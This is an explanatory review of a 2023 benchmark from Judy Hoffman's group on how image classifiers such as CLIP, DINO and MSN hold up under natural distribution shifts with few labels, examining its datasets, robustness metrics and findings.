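# Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts: The 2023 Benchmark from Judy Hoffman's Group

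## The question the study asked and the claims it tested

Ecologists use camera traps, which photograph animals that move past, to find out which species live in an area. Sorting the pictures by hand is slow, so a research team might label a few thousand by species and use them to train an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. When the team then sets up cameras at new sites, the species are the same, but the vegetation, lighting and picture quality are different, and the classifier makes more mistakes. The change in the pictures is a distribution shift, a difference between the images a classifier learned from and the images it classifies in use. Researchers call the shift natural when it arises in the world, for instance from a new site, camera or hospital, and not from noise that someone has added to the pictures.

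A few thousand photographs are rarely enough to train a modern image network from scratch. The team would start from a pretrained network, which has already learned general visual features from a much larger collection, usually ImageNet. ImageNet holds more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes of objects and scenes. The last layer of a network, its classifier head, turns the features into a score for each class. A network pretrained on ImageNet has no head for the team's species, so the team adds one and trains it on the labelled photographs. The team can leave the rest of the network frozen or go on to adjust every layer, and both are forms of fine-tuning.

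Some networks need no labelled photographs. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from about 400 million image-text pairs to match pictures with captions. A user can write a caption for each species, such as "a photo of a zebra", and CLIP will pick the one that best fits a picture. This is called zero-shot use, and the captions supply the classifier head.

Measuring how well any of these classifiers copes with the new sites takes two numbers. In-domain accuracy is accuracy on unseen images from the same source as the training images, here the old cameras. Out-of-domain accuracy is accuracy on images from a shifted source. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, tested a large CLIP model on iWildCam, a public collection of camera-trap photographs. After fine-tuning, the model scored 52.1 out of 100 in-domain and 39.9 at new sites, on a measure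 that gives every species equal weight. Used zero-shot, it scored 15.1 and 15.5. A small gap between the two scores is therefore not enough to make a classifier good, since the zero-shot model lost nothing at the new sites but scored poorly on both.

Fine-tuning requires choosing a pretrained network and a fine-tuning method. By 2022, many published experiments had informed both choices, but most used hundreds of thousands or millions of labelled images. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) tested whether the same conclusions hold with roughly 1,000 to 30,000 labelled images, which they call the low-shot setting. They used ImageNet, iWildCam and Camelyon, which contains tissue scans from several hospitals.

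The study came from Judy Hoffman's group at Georgia Tech. Hoffman told the conference newspaper CVPR Daily that she tries to understand "how systems might fail when assumptions change about the input data distribution", and her homepage lists data-efficient adaptation and building benchmarks among her aims.

### Three beliefs from full-data research

Singh and colleagues drew three conclusions from the literature up to 2022. They describe what researchers believed at the time, and all three were based on full-data training (fine-tuning on the whole labelled set).

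One claim concerned networks pretrained on ImageNet alone, among which self-supervised vision transformers seemed more robust than supervised networks and than convolutional ones, and newer models seemed better than older ones. A convolutional network, the standard design of the 2010s, slides small filters across an image, while a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence. Supervised pretraining uses ImageNet's labels. Self-supervised pretraining ignores them and trains the network on a task built from the images themselves. In masked autoencoders (MAE), by Kaiming He and colleagues, the network reconstructs hidden patches of an image. In MSN, which Assran and colleagues presented in *Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning* (2022), the network learns to give matching outputs for a partly hidden image and the whole one.

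According to Singh and colleagues, both methods beat the previous best on some shifted versions of ImageNet, such as sketches and artistic renditions of the same objects, without any added technique for robustness. A plausible reason is that a network whose features stay stable when part of an object disappears should also cope better with an unfamiliar view of it. The MSN paper also reports that the model's features "excel at label-efficient learning", which is relevant to anyone with few labels. Its authors caution that the best choice of what the features should ignore may depend on the dataset and the task. Robustness and label efficiency were also tested separately. The few-label comparisons on ImageNet used in-domain accuracy, and the tests on shifted images followed fine-tuning on all of ImageNet.

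The case for CLIP was even stronger. The large CLIP model that Wortsman and colleagues studied reached about 76% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 73% over five shifted versions of it, a drop of only three points. It correctly classified about 77% of the images in one of the five, ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that a standard convolutional network gets wrong. An earlier survey by Taori and colleagues had found no training technique that gave consistent gains across shifts of this kind. Zero-shot CLIP was the first model to do so, and Wortsman and colleagues took this as evidence that pretraining on large and varied data was the way to robustness. Singh and colleagues stated the belief that models such as CLIP are more robust than models pretrained on ImageNet, even without further help. But Wortsman and colleagues had already noted that the advantage was largest in zero-shot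 use, and that the zero-shot model scored below 30% on wildlife photographs and satellite images.

That limit led to the belief about fine-tuning. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned all of CLIP on ImageNet in the ordinary way, its ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, but its average accuracy on the five shifted sets fell from 73.4% to 68.6%. Several groups then proposed gentler methods. LP-FT, by Kumar and colleagues, trains the head before adjusting the rest of the network. WiSE-FT, by Wortsman and colleagues, averages the weights of the fine-tuned and zero-shot models. Model soups average the weights of several fine-tuned models. These methods are robustness interventions, a term for any model or training method meant to raise out-of-domain accuracy.

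People found the approach convincing because of results like WiSE-FT's. With an equal mix of zero-shot and fine-tuned weights, CLIP reached 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the shifted sets, beating both original models on each. On iWildCam, the score at new sites rose from 39.9 to 46.1, and the in-domain score rose too. The averaging required no extra computation in training or in use. Wortsman and colleagues called the method "universally applicable in the problems we studied", which was fair on this evidence.

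### Why few labels might change the answer

Singh and colleagues did not dispute these results, but they questioned the amount of labelled data behind them. Their conference poster put the usual amount at about a million in-domain images and their own at about ten thousand. Few practitioners have a million labelled images. Camera-trap pictures vary in quality, lighting and pose, which makes consistent labelling difficult and expensive, and some of the animals are rare or endangered, so there may be few photographs to label. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) also named medical imaging and camera traps as fields where collecting more data can be unrealistic. Classifiers in these fields regularly move to a new hospital or a new site.

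A small training set also covers fewer of the conditions a classifier will meet later. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) argued in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* that some shift at test time becomes almost certain as the fine-tuning set shrinks.

It was unclear in advance whether having few labels would help or hurt robustness. Wortsman and colleagues found that heavier fine-tuning reduces robustness. When they raised the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the network, ImageNet accuracy rose by 5 points while accuracy on the shifted sets fell by 8. A lightly fine-tuned network might therefore keep more of what it learned in pretraining. However, a new head trained on a handful of sites may come to depend on accidental features of those sites. The team would also have trouble noticing this, since it is unlikely to have spare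 labels from places where it has not yet worked, and accuracy on familiar data is a poor substitute. In the same experiments, two training runs that differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet could differ by as much as 8 points under shift.

### Whether the study was the first

Singh and colleagues call their work the "first in-depth study" of robustness to natural shifts in low-shot settings. They cite earlier papers that varied the amount of training data, but say those papers left out recent pretraining and fine-tuning methods. This is correct for the two broadest papers, although both had already reached similar conclusions.

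Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six datasets, including iWildCam and Camelyon17 (the source of the Camelyon images). In one series of runs, they reduced the total number of training images. With fewer images, hand-designed augmentation, which crops or recolours the training images, did poorly. Pretraining on ImageNet held up well on average, but it did not always help on iWildCam or Camelyon17. Wiles and colleagues concluded that no single method always performs best. They did not test newer self-supervised pretraining methods and suggested them for later work.

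Wenzel and colleagues also tested smaller training sets. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks of nine designs on 172 pairs of training and shifted test sets, using full training sets and subsets with 100 and 10 images per class. Camelyon17 has two classes, tumour and no tumour, so its smallest subset has 20 images, compared with 3,000 in the study by Singh and colleagues. With full data, fine-tuning the whole network was better than training only the head on most tasks. With 10 images per class, training only the head was better on 40% of tasks. These results were evidence in 2022 that the best way to fine-tune can depend on the number of labels, but they came from conventional ImageNet networks. The comparison didn't include CLIP, self-supervised models or any of the newer fine-tuning methods.

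The WiSE-FT paper is a bigger problem for the claim to be first. In an appendix, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 16 images per ImageNet class, about 16,000 in all, which is well inside the low-shot range. They then tested it on four shifted versions of ImageNet. WiSE-FT scored 78.5% on artistic renditions and 49.7% on sketches, against 75.3% and 47.9% for CoOp, a rival method that keeps CLIP's network fixed and trains the wording of its captions in numerical form. The CoOp figures came from that method's own paper, so at least two groups had published low-shot results under natural shift before 2023. Wortsman and colleagues also ran tests with 1 to 50 images per class on seven datasets, but in those tests they trained only the head and reported only in-domain accuracy.

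Singh and colleagues therefore overstate the gap for CLIP on ImageNet when they write that the effect of having less labelled data "remains unknown". The statement is much more accurate for wildlife photographs and tissue scans, since WiSE-FT's gains on iWildCam came from training on the full dataset. None of these earlier papers used few labels to compare CLIP, self-supervised transformers and the new fine-tuning methods on shifts outside ImageNet. The claim to be "in-depth" is reasonable if it refers to that comparison.

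The study supported the earlier beliefs only in part. With few labels, self-supervised vision transformers generally did better than supervised and convolutional networks, but no single pretrained model or model size was best on all three datasets. CLIP was more robust on ImageNet, but networks pretrained only on ImageNet could beat it on iWildCam and Camelyon. Fine-tuning methods that improve robustness with full data can fail to do so with few labels on datasets other than ImageNet. Singh and colleagues reported one consistent exception, WiSE-FT applied to CLIP.

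## How the experiments were run and scored

For each of the three datasets, Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on small labelled sets, measured in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy, and used the two to calculate robustness scores. Some of these scores are more reliable than others, because they depend heavily on the baseline and on how the team chose its training settings.

### The datasets and the meaning of "low-shot"

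The ImageNet experiments used training subsets from the MSN paper, with 1, 5 or about 13 images for each of the 1,000 classes. Out-of-domain accuracy is the average over five test sets. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 of the classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains about 50,000 sketches. ImageNet-A contains photographs from 200 classes that ResNet-50, a convolutional network, misclassifies. ImageNet-V2 is a newer set of images similar to the original test set. ObjectNet shows objects from 113 of the classes with varied rotations, viewpoints and backgrounds.

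The other two datasets come from WILDS, a public benchmark for natural shifts. iWildCam covers 182 species, and its shifted test pictures come from new camera sites. Some species are much more common than others, so Singh and colleagues took 1%, 10% or 20% of the pictures of each species, always at least one, and scored classifiers by their accuracy averaged across species. Camelyon consists of images of tissue patches, each 96 pixels wide, and its test patches come from new hospitals.

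| | ImageNet | iWildCam | Camelyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 1,000 | 182 | 2 |
| Low-shot training sets (total images) | 1,000; 5,000; about 13,000 | 1,370; 12,973; 25,931 | 3,000; 15,000; 30,000 |
| Images per class in the smallest set | 1 | 1 to 480 | 1,500 |
| Full training set | over a million | 129,809 | 302,436 |
| In-domain validation images | about 50,000 | 7,314 | 33,560 |
| Shifted test images | five test sets | 14,961 | 34,904 |

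In research on learning from few examples, a "shot" usually means one labelled image per class, but "low-shot" in this study refers to the total number of images. Camelyon's smallest set has 1,500 times as many images per class as ImageNet's smallest. ImageNet's largest low-shot set is about 1% of its full dataset, roughly the same share as the smallest iWildCam and Camelyon sets are of theirs. Comparisons between training sizes are therefore safer within a dataset than across datasets.

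The iWildCam subsets may also be easier than a real small project's data. The team sampled by species, not by camera, so even 1,370 pictures probably cover many sites, whereas ecologists who had labelled that many might have taken them all from a few cameras.

### Turning accuracy into robustness

Out-of-domain accuracy alone can be a misleading measure of robustness. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) gave the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly better under shift, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5. Models that do better on the standard test usually also do better under shift, so Taori and colleagues proposed measuring effective robustness (ρ), which counts only the accuracy under shift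 beyond what a model's standard score would predict.

The prediction requires a baseline curve, β. Singh and colleagues fitted one for each dataset, using "standard" models, which were pretrained only on ImageNet and had no robustness intervention. For ImageNet they used eight self-supervised networks trained with MSN, DINO or SwAV. DINO trains a student network to match a teacher's features for different crops of an image, and SwAV trains a network to assign different views of an image to the same cluster. For iWildCam and Camelyon they used ten networks, three of them supervised. They left supervised networks out of the ImageNet fit because these had already seen all of ImageNet's labels.

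They trained these networks on several small subsets and, in some cases, on the full dataset. Each trained network gave one point on a plot of out-of-domain against in-domain accuracy. The points lie closer to a straight line after a logit transformation. The logit of an accuracy x is ln(x/(1−x)), the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. It is zero at 50% and stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Linear regression on the logits gives a slope w and an intercept b, and σ, the inverse of the logit, converts the result back into an accuracy:

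β(x) = σ(w·logit(x) + b)

ρ = out-of-domain accuracy − β(in-domain accuracy)

The other score, relative robustness or τ, is simpler:

τ = out-of-domain accuracy − out-of-domain accuracy of the reference model

The main reference model is MSN ViT-B, a base-size vision transformer, trained on the same number of labelled images but without the intervention.

For example, zero-shot CLIP has an in-domain accuracy of 67.93% on ImageNet, and the logit of 0.6793 is about 0.751. For ImageNet, w is 0.825 and b is −1.609, so w·logit(x) + b is about −0.990, and applying σ gives 27.1%. This is the out-of-domain accuracy expected of a standard model with the same in-domain accuracy as CLIP. CLIP's actual out-of-domain accuracy was 57.37%, so ρ is about 30.3 points. The MSN reference scored 18.69% after training on one image per class, so τ is 38.68 points.

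Singh and colleagues misprint the logit as ln(1/(1−x)). Taken literally, this formula and its inverse predict an accuracy below zero for CLIP. With the usual σ instead of that inverse, the formula gives a ρ of about 23.5, but the published value is 30.28. The calculation above uses the standard form, ln(x/(1−x)), which reproduces the published value to within rounding, as it does for zero-shot CLIP on iWildCam (8.46) and Camelyon (−14.63). The error is almost certainly in the typesetting and not in the experiments.

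An intervention counts as improving robustness only if ρ and τ are both above zero. Taori and colleagues introduced the second condition because a method can raise ρ while making a classifier worse. On one set of video frames, networks trained to resist deliberately altered images had an average ρ of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions had an average τ of −8.5. Similarly, zero-shot CLIP on iWildCam scored 9.67% in-domain and 16.82% at new sites, which gives a positive ρ, but the MSN reference trained on the full dataset scored 39.98% there.

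A score barely above zero may not mean much, so Singh and colleagues added a stricter test. They measured how far each standard model lies from the curve on the logit scale (its residual) and calculated the standard deviation of these distances, d. They then raised the whole curve by one standard deviation:

raised curve = σ(w·logit(x) + b + d)

The printed version of this formula omits the logit. An intervention improves robustness "significantly" if its out-of-domain accuracy is above the raised curve and τ is above zero. For zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet, where d is 0.136, this raises the required out-of-domain accuracy from 27.1% to 29.9%. On Camelyon, where d is 0.268, a model with 90% in-domain accuracy must reach 83.9% out of domain instead of 79.9%. For its improvement on a whole dataset to be called significant, an intervention must meet both conditions with full data and in most of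 the low-shot settings.

This test is fairly lenient, and Singh and colleagues call it "milder". If the residuals are normally distributed, about one in six standard models would be above the raised curve without any intervention. The test also doesn't account for how much results vary between repeated training runs.

### How good the baseline is

ρ is only as reliable as the curve behind it. The usual check is R², the share of the variation in out-of-domain accuracy that the curve explains, and *Data Curation Matters* (2025) also describes it as the standard way to judge whether in-domain accuracy predicts performance under shift. Singh and colleagues report an R² of 0.94 for ImageNet and 0.96 for iWildCam, but only 0.50 for Camelyon. The Camelyon curve is off by 3.44 points on average, about twice the error on the other datasets. Several interventions on Camelyon have a ρ within half a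 point of zero, and with an error of that size it makes little difference whether such a value is positive or negative.

The team recognised this and prioritised τ on Camelyon, since τ does not depend on the curve. That was sensible, but τ lacks the correction for in-domain accuracy that was the reason for using ρ. A model can have a high τ on Camelyon just because it is a better tumour classifier overall.

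*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports a pattern similar to Camelyon's for shifts in which the mix of labels from each data source changes between training and use. Across five training runs, a model's in-domain accuracy on its worst-served group was a poor predictor of the same measure out-of-domain. The size of the shift was a much better predictor. Camelyon differs in that its classes are balanced, but both settings involve data from several sources, and in both a good in-domain score is little evidence of how well a model will do on a new source.

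The ImageNet curve fits well, although it combines test sets that behave differently. Taori and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet-A does not follow a single line. Models weaker than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on it, while stronger models improved steeply. Most of the low-shot networks are in the weaker group, so ImageNet-A probably adds to CLIP's lead over them. Taori and colleagues also compared accuracy on each shifted set with ImageNet accuracy on the same classes, whereas Singh and colleagues compare the average across all five sets with a single ImageNet accuracy. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also uses this common shortcut to define effective robustness on averaged shifts.

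A more serious problem arises when models have learned from different data. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared networks trained on ImageNet with CLIP-type networks trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC networks looked more robust when they measured in-domain accuracy on ImageNet, but the ImageNet networks looked more robust when they measured it on YFCC images. A model gets a lower in-domain score on a source it did not learn from, so the curve predicts lower accuracy under shift, and the model seems to exceed that prediction.

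To address this, Shi and colleagues predicted out-of-domain accuracy from two in-domain scores at once, one for each training source. Average effective robustness then fell from 5.96 points to zero for CLIP-type networks trained on LAION, a public collection of image-text pairs, and from 22.59 to 1.30 for a group of larger, downloaded LAION models. They concluded that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than ordinary classifiers when the evaluation accounts for both sources.

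CLIP's ρ of 30.3 comes from the older method, which uses ImageNet as the only in-domain test, and could be much smaller under the new one. This is hard to check because the new method requires knowing what a model was trained on, and OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data. Singh and colleagues noted that it is unclear what counts as in-domain for CLIP, so they kept it out of the standard models and treated it as an intervention. That keeps CLIP from distorting the curve, but CLIP's own ρ still depends on its ImageNet score. The choice of method does not change CLIP's accuracy of 57.37%, which can still benefit someone who needs to classify sketches and paintings, whatever its source.

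Values of ρ from different papers are also hard to compare, because researchers use different baselines. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024), for example, the baseline models are trained from scratch, so ρ includes the whole benefit of pretraining. Singh and colleagues use baseline models that are all pretrained on ImageNet, so their ρ measures only what an intervention adds to that pretraining.

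### What the reference model leaves out

τ avoids the curve but depends on the reference, which changes with the amount of data. In the low-shot runs, Singh and colleagues froze the MSN network and trained only a classifier head. With full data, they generally fine-tuned the whole network. LP-FT, which trains the head first and then everything else, therefore has a different comparison in each case. With few labels, its τ includes whatever the classifier gains from adjusting the network at all. With full data, the reference already has that gain. On iWildCam, LP-FT's τ fell from 6.21 points with 25,931 images to −0.17 with the full set, and some of that drop may come from the stronger reference.

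The choice of head also affects accuracy. The team tried three kinds and kept the one with the best in-domain accuracy on each dataset. For the small MSN transformer on Camelyon, average accuracy at new hospitals was 69.73% with logistic regression and 75.66% with the head they chose. This difference of almost six points, before any intervention, is as large as many of the effects in the study.

For CLIP with WiSE-FT, τ is still measured against MSN, so it combines the effect of switching to a different pretrained network with the effect of averaging weights. It shows whether the combination beats MSN, but not how much WiSE-FT contributed. Singh and colleagues repeated the analysis with DINO as the reference and reported the same overall pattern, but the zero-shot CLIP rows in the DINO table seem to be copied from the MSN version. DINO scored 14.15% on the shifted ImageNet sets after training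 on one image per class, which would make CLIP's τ 43.22 points, but the table lists 38.68, the same value as in the MSN version.

### Validation images that a small project would not have

Researchers usually choose a classifier's training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, by checking accuracy on a separate labelled validation set. Singh and colleagues shrank the training sets but kept the validation sets at full size. A team with 1,370 labelled iWildCam images for training would have needed another 7,314 for validation to copy their procedure. For the smallest Camelyon training set, the validation images outnumber the training images by eleven to one.

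Other researchers have made this criticism of work on CLIP with few labels. In *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues (2023) examined methods that add small trainable parts to CLIP. When they applied the best settings for one dataset to another, as someone without validation data might have to do, performance fell by up to 21% relative to a simple trained head that started from CLIP's own text descriptions. The more elaborate methods beat this head only when tuned separately for each task.

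The evidence is mixed on whether a team can also use its few training images for validation. In *Few-shot Adaptation to Distribution Shifts By Mixing Source and Target Embeddings* (2023), cross-validation, which holds out part of the training images in turn, worked reasonably well with as few as four images from the new source. Results were mostly within 10% of those with a large validation set, and the same method performed best. But according to *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* (2026), Luo and colleagues consider cross-validation on so few images unreliable and think that access to tuning data largely determines published rankings.

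Another option is to find validation images elsewhere. Wang, Liu and Kong (2025), in *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition*, fine-tuned CLIP on 16 images per ImageNet class and retrieved related pictures from LAION. Choosing by accuracy on the training images meant stopping too late, while choosing by accuracy on the retrieved pictures meant not fine-tuning at all. They combined the two, choosing the point where the model had gained a lot on the first without losing much on the second. This rule led them to fine-tune only the top four layers, which gave 61.80% accuracy on four shifted ImageNet sets, compared with 59.33% for fine-tuning the whole network. The approach suits everyday objects, but web pictures that resemble tissue patches or night-time camera-trap photographs would be much harder to find.

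The large validation sets probably helped some methods in the study by Singh and colleagues more than others. For LP-FT with CLIP on iWildCam and Camelyon, the team searched over twelve combinations of settings. For model soups, they added a network to the average only if it raised validation accuracy. The frozen reference had far fewer settings to tune. The interventions may therefore look better than they would in a project where labels are scarce even for validation. This makes their successes less certain and their failures harder to attribute to poor tuning, since most small teams could not tune them as thoroughly.

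## Whether robust pretraining stays robust with few labels

The supervised networks in this comparison learned from ImageNet's images and labels. DINO and MSN learned from the same images without labels. DINO was trained to match different crops of an image, and MSN to match partly hidden images to whole ones. CLIP learned from captioned images, about 300 times as many as ImageNet contains.

Singh and colleagues compared the networks with few labels by freezing each one, training a classifier head on its features and averaging the results over the three low-shot training sizes. The table gives out-of-domain accuracy in per cent. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 14 million images. The supervised networks have no ImageNet score because they had already been trained on its labels.

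| Pretrained network | ImageNet | iWildCam | Camelyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSN ViT-S | 21.51 | 19.99 | 75.67 |
| DINO ViT-S | 19.09 | 19.75 | 85.09 |
| MSN ViT-B | 22.81 | 19.65 | 78.84 |
| DINO ViT-B | 21.98 | 19.82 | 84.33 |
| Supervised ViT-B (ImageNet) | – | 18.57 | 83.24 |
| Supervised ViT-B (ImageNet-21k) | – | 16.90 | 81.07 |
| CLIP ViT-B, trained head | 27.50 | 19.10 | 77.30 |
| CLIP ViT-B, zero-shot | 57.37 | 16.82 | 51.55 |

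### Networks pretrained on ImageNet alone

The finding that no single network is best everywhere comes almost entirely from Camelyon. DINO ViT-S is the weakest of the four self-supervised networks on ImageNet but the strongest on Camelyon, where it beats MSN ViT-S by more than nine points. A hospital team relying on the ImageNet results would choose MSN ViT-B and score about six points lower at a new hospital than it would with DINO ViT-S.

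On iWildCam, the four networks' averages are within 0.34 points of each other. Singh and colleagues count this as a win for the small MSN network, but they give no error bars for the comparison, and the choice of head matters more than the choice of network. When they replaced the head on MSN ViT-S with one that picks the species whose average features are nearest to the picture's, accuracy at new sites rose from 19.99% to 20.72%. The order also changed with the amount of training data, with MSN ViT-B slightly ahead of DINO ViT-B at 1,370 pictures and slightly behind at 12,973 and 25,931. A clear gap appeared only with the full training set, where DINO reached 42.99% and MSN 39.98%. For an ecologist with a few thousand labelled pictures, the four are effectively tied.

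Model size isn't a reliable guide either. The larger version of each network did better on ImageNet, but on Camelyon the larger MSN did about three points better than the smaller one, while the larger DINO did almost one point worse.

The claim that self-supervised transformers generally beat supervised ones also needs qualifying, because it could only be tested on iWildCam and Camelyon, where the results were mixed. DINO ViT-B beat the supervised ViT-B by little more than a point on each. MSN ViT-B won by a similar margin on iWildCam but lost at Camelyon's new hospital, 78.84% to 83.24%. At the hospitals that supplied the training images, MSN was ahead, 86.40% to 83.35%, but its accuracy fell by more than seven points at the new hospital, while the supervised network's barely changed. Choosing between the two by their accuracy at the training hospitals would therefore have favored MSN, the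 less accurate model at the new one. One possible reason for MSN's drop is that tissue patches, which have no central object, are very unlike the photographs it learned from.

The evidence for transformers over convolutional networks is stronger, at least for the designs in the study. CLIP comes in both forms, so the two can be compared with the same pretraining method. With a trained head, the transformer scored 27.50% on the shifted ImageNet sets and the convolutional ResNet-50 scored 11.24%. The transformer also led by about five points on iWildCam and 13 on Camelyon. However, it is the larger network.

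ResNet-50 is an old design, however, and newer convolutional networks do much better. *Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023), which Hoffman and Chattopadhyay co-authored, compared publicly available pretrained networks in more than 1,500 training runs. ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network with supervised pretraining on ImageNet-21k, performed best both overall and under shift in image classification. Singh and colleagues didn't test it, so their result is a reason to avoid ResNet-50, not convolutional networks in general.

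### Larger pretraining sets

CLIP kept its lead on ImageNet. With a trained head, it scored 27.50% on the shifted sets, compared with 21.98% for DINO ViT-B. But zero-shot CLIP, which uses the same network and no labels, scored 57.37%. For these everyday objects, training a new head on 1 to 13 photographs per class lost about half of the accuracy CLIP had gained from captions.

CLIP's training on captions helped little on the specialised datasets. On Camelyon, zero-shot CLIP scored 51.55%, where guessing between the two classes would give 50%. With a trained head it reached 77.3%, seven points behind DINO ViT-B. It also trailed DINO on iWildCam, but only by 0.72 points, about the same as the effect of changing the head on MSN ViT-S. Singh and colleagues describe DINO as "much better" than CLIP on both datasets, but this is true only of Camelyon.

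Even the Camelyon result depends on freezing the network. When Singh and colleagues fine-tuned all of CLIP's layers, its average accuracy at the new hospital over the three low-shot sizes was 87.71%, higher than that of any frozen network in the table. CLIP's frozen features were a poor match for tissue patches, but they were a good starting point for fine-tuning.

ImageNet-21k supervision did worse than ordinary ImageNet supervision on both specialised datasets, by 1.7 points on iWildCam and 2.2 on Camelyon. This is only weak evidence that more pretraining data hurts, because the networks also differ in how they were trained. The ImageNet network is DeiT, which Touvron and colleagues designed to train well on limited data.

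In *Battle of the Backbones*, by contrast, Goldblum and colleagues found that among ViT-B networks, self-supervised pretraining beat supervised pretraining on ImageNet, but supervised pretraining on ImageNet-21k beat both. Networks that did well on one task also usually did well on others, with rank correlations typically above 0.8, which would favour a single general-purpose choice. However, their classification tests under shift used variants of ImageNet and a move from computer-generated images to photographs, with no new hospitals or camera sites. When they trained on 1% and 10% of the labels, they measured only in-domain accuracy. Their rankings therefore don't settle which network to use on Camelyon with 3,000 labels.

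A study of iWildCam suggests that the number of labels has little to do with CLIP's lack of an advantage there. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, pretrained networks on different collections of images, fine-tuned them on the full iWildCam training set and measured effective robustness. The amount of pretraining data mattered most. Pretraining on 5,000 images gave about the same robustness as no pretraining, while 25,000 images gave a clear gain. The content of the images mattered surprisingly little, since pretraining on ImageNet's objects made networks as robust to new camera sites as pretraining on its animals.

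Ramanujan and colleagues also fine-tuned several CLIP models, including OpenAI's originals. All of them fell on the same trend line as the networks pretrained on ImageNet. More pretraining data improved effective robustness up to the size of ImageNet, but CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs didn't improve it further. These models were fine-tuned on about 129,000 labelled images, so a shortage of labels can't explain the lack of further improvement.

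Having few labels does seem to matter when a team fine-tunes all of CLIP's weights on everyday objects. In *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned networks on one variant of ImageNet, such as sketches or cartoons, and measured how their accuracy changed on the other variants. They did this for each of eight variants and averaged the changes. A ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet gained 1.3 points. OpenAI's CLIP lost 38.0 points, and a CLIP model pretrained on two billion image-text pairs from LAION lost 38.1. Both CLIP models started out more accurate than the ImageNet network and ended up less accurate.

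Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the LAION model on subsets of ImageNet, and smaller subsets led to much lower accuracy, both on ImageNet and under distribution shift. Changing the learning rate and the length of training did not remove the effect. However, the main comparison used one learning rate for every network. Wortsman and colleagues had already shown that CLIP's robustness is sensitive to the learning rate, so tuning it more carefully might reduce the 38-point loss.

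When Hwang and colleagues froze the networks and trained only the head, the two CLIP models lost just 2.0 points. Singh and colleagues also froze CLIP for their comparison, so this kind of forgetting does not explain its weak results on Camelyon. Full fine-tuning may have helped there because CLIP could barely tell tumour from normal tissue beforehand and so had little accuracy to lose, whereas it had a great deal to lose on sketches and cartoons.

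Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, found that a frozen CLIP network can be fragile too. They trained heads on CLIP's features and added noise to the test images in small steps. On clean handwritten digits, CLIP matched a network trained from scratch, but at the lightest level of noise, the ResNet-50 version of CLIP fell behind by more than 40 points. On 15 classes of birds from ImageNet, networks pretrained on ImageNet were generally more robust than CLIP to both noise and low resolution, and their lead grew as the images got worse.

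These shifts are artificial, and the experiment did not restrict the number of labels. The bird test also favours the ImageNet networks, which had learned those same 15 classes in pretraining. Still, it supports the narrower claim that a head trained on CLIP's features can do very well on familiar images and still fail under a mild change that was rare in CLIP's pretraining data. Li and colleagues suggest that this rarity explains CLIP's trouble with noise, and the narrower claim also applies to Camelyon.

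### More labels, lower accuracy at a new hospital

On Camelyon, DINO ViT-B became less accurate at the new hospital as the number of training labels grew. Singh and colleagues include this result in their appendix but do not discuss it.

| Labelled training images | DINO ViT-B | MSN ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 86.41% | 79.10% |
| 15,000 | 83.88% | 78.96% |
| 30,000 | 82.69% | 77.38% |
| 302,436 (full set) | 81.83% | 80.09% |

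The three low-shot values for MSN average 78.48%, not the 78.84% in the main comparison, probably because someone swapped two digits. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion here.

DINO's network stayed frozen as the training set grew from 3,000 to 30,000 images, so the loss of 3.7 points must come from the head. One likely reason is that the extra labels added little variety. According to *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), all of the Camelyon patches come from 50 slides at five hospitals, and only three of those hospitals supply training images. The additional patches are therefore more pieces of the same few slides. With more patches, a head can fit finer differences between tumour and normal tissue, including differences in stain or scanner that hold only at those three hospitals.

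The length of training may also matter. Singh and colleagues trained this type of head for 100 passes through the data in batches of 16, whatever the size of the training set, so the head with 30,000 images received ten times as many updates as the head with 3,000. Their results cannot separate the effect of more images from the effect of more updates. Training on the larger set for fewer passes would test this and take little compute. If the extra updates are the cause, a team could keep its extra labels and stop training earlier.

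The last row comes from fine-tuning the whole network, so the changes from the previous row don't isolate the effect of more labels. DINO lost a further 0.9 points at this step, while MSN gained 2.7.

These figures have no error bars, but the fall is steady for DINO, and MSN also declined over the low-shot range. On iWildCam, by contrast, DINO's accuracy at new sites rose from 13.77% with the smallest training set to 23.78% with the largest low-shot one. A hospital team should therefore spread its labelling budget over more slides and, if possible, more hospitals before labelling more patches from the same slides.

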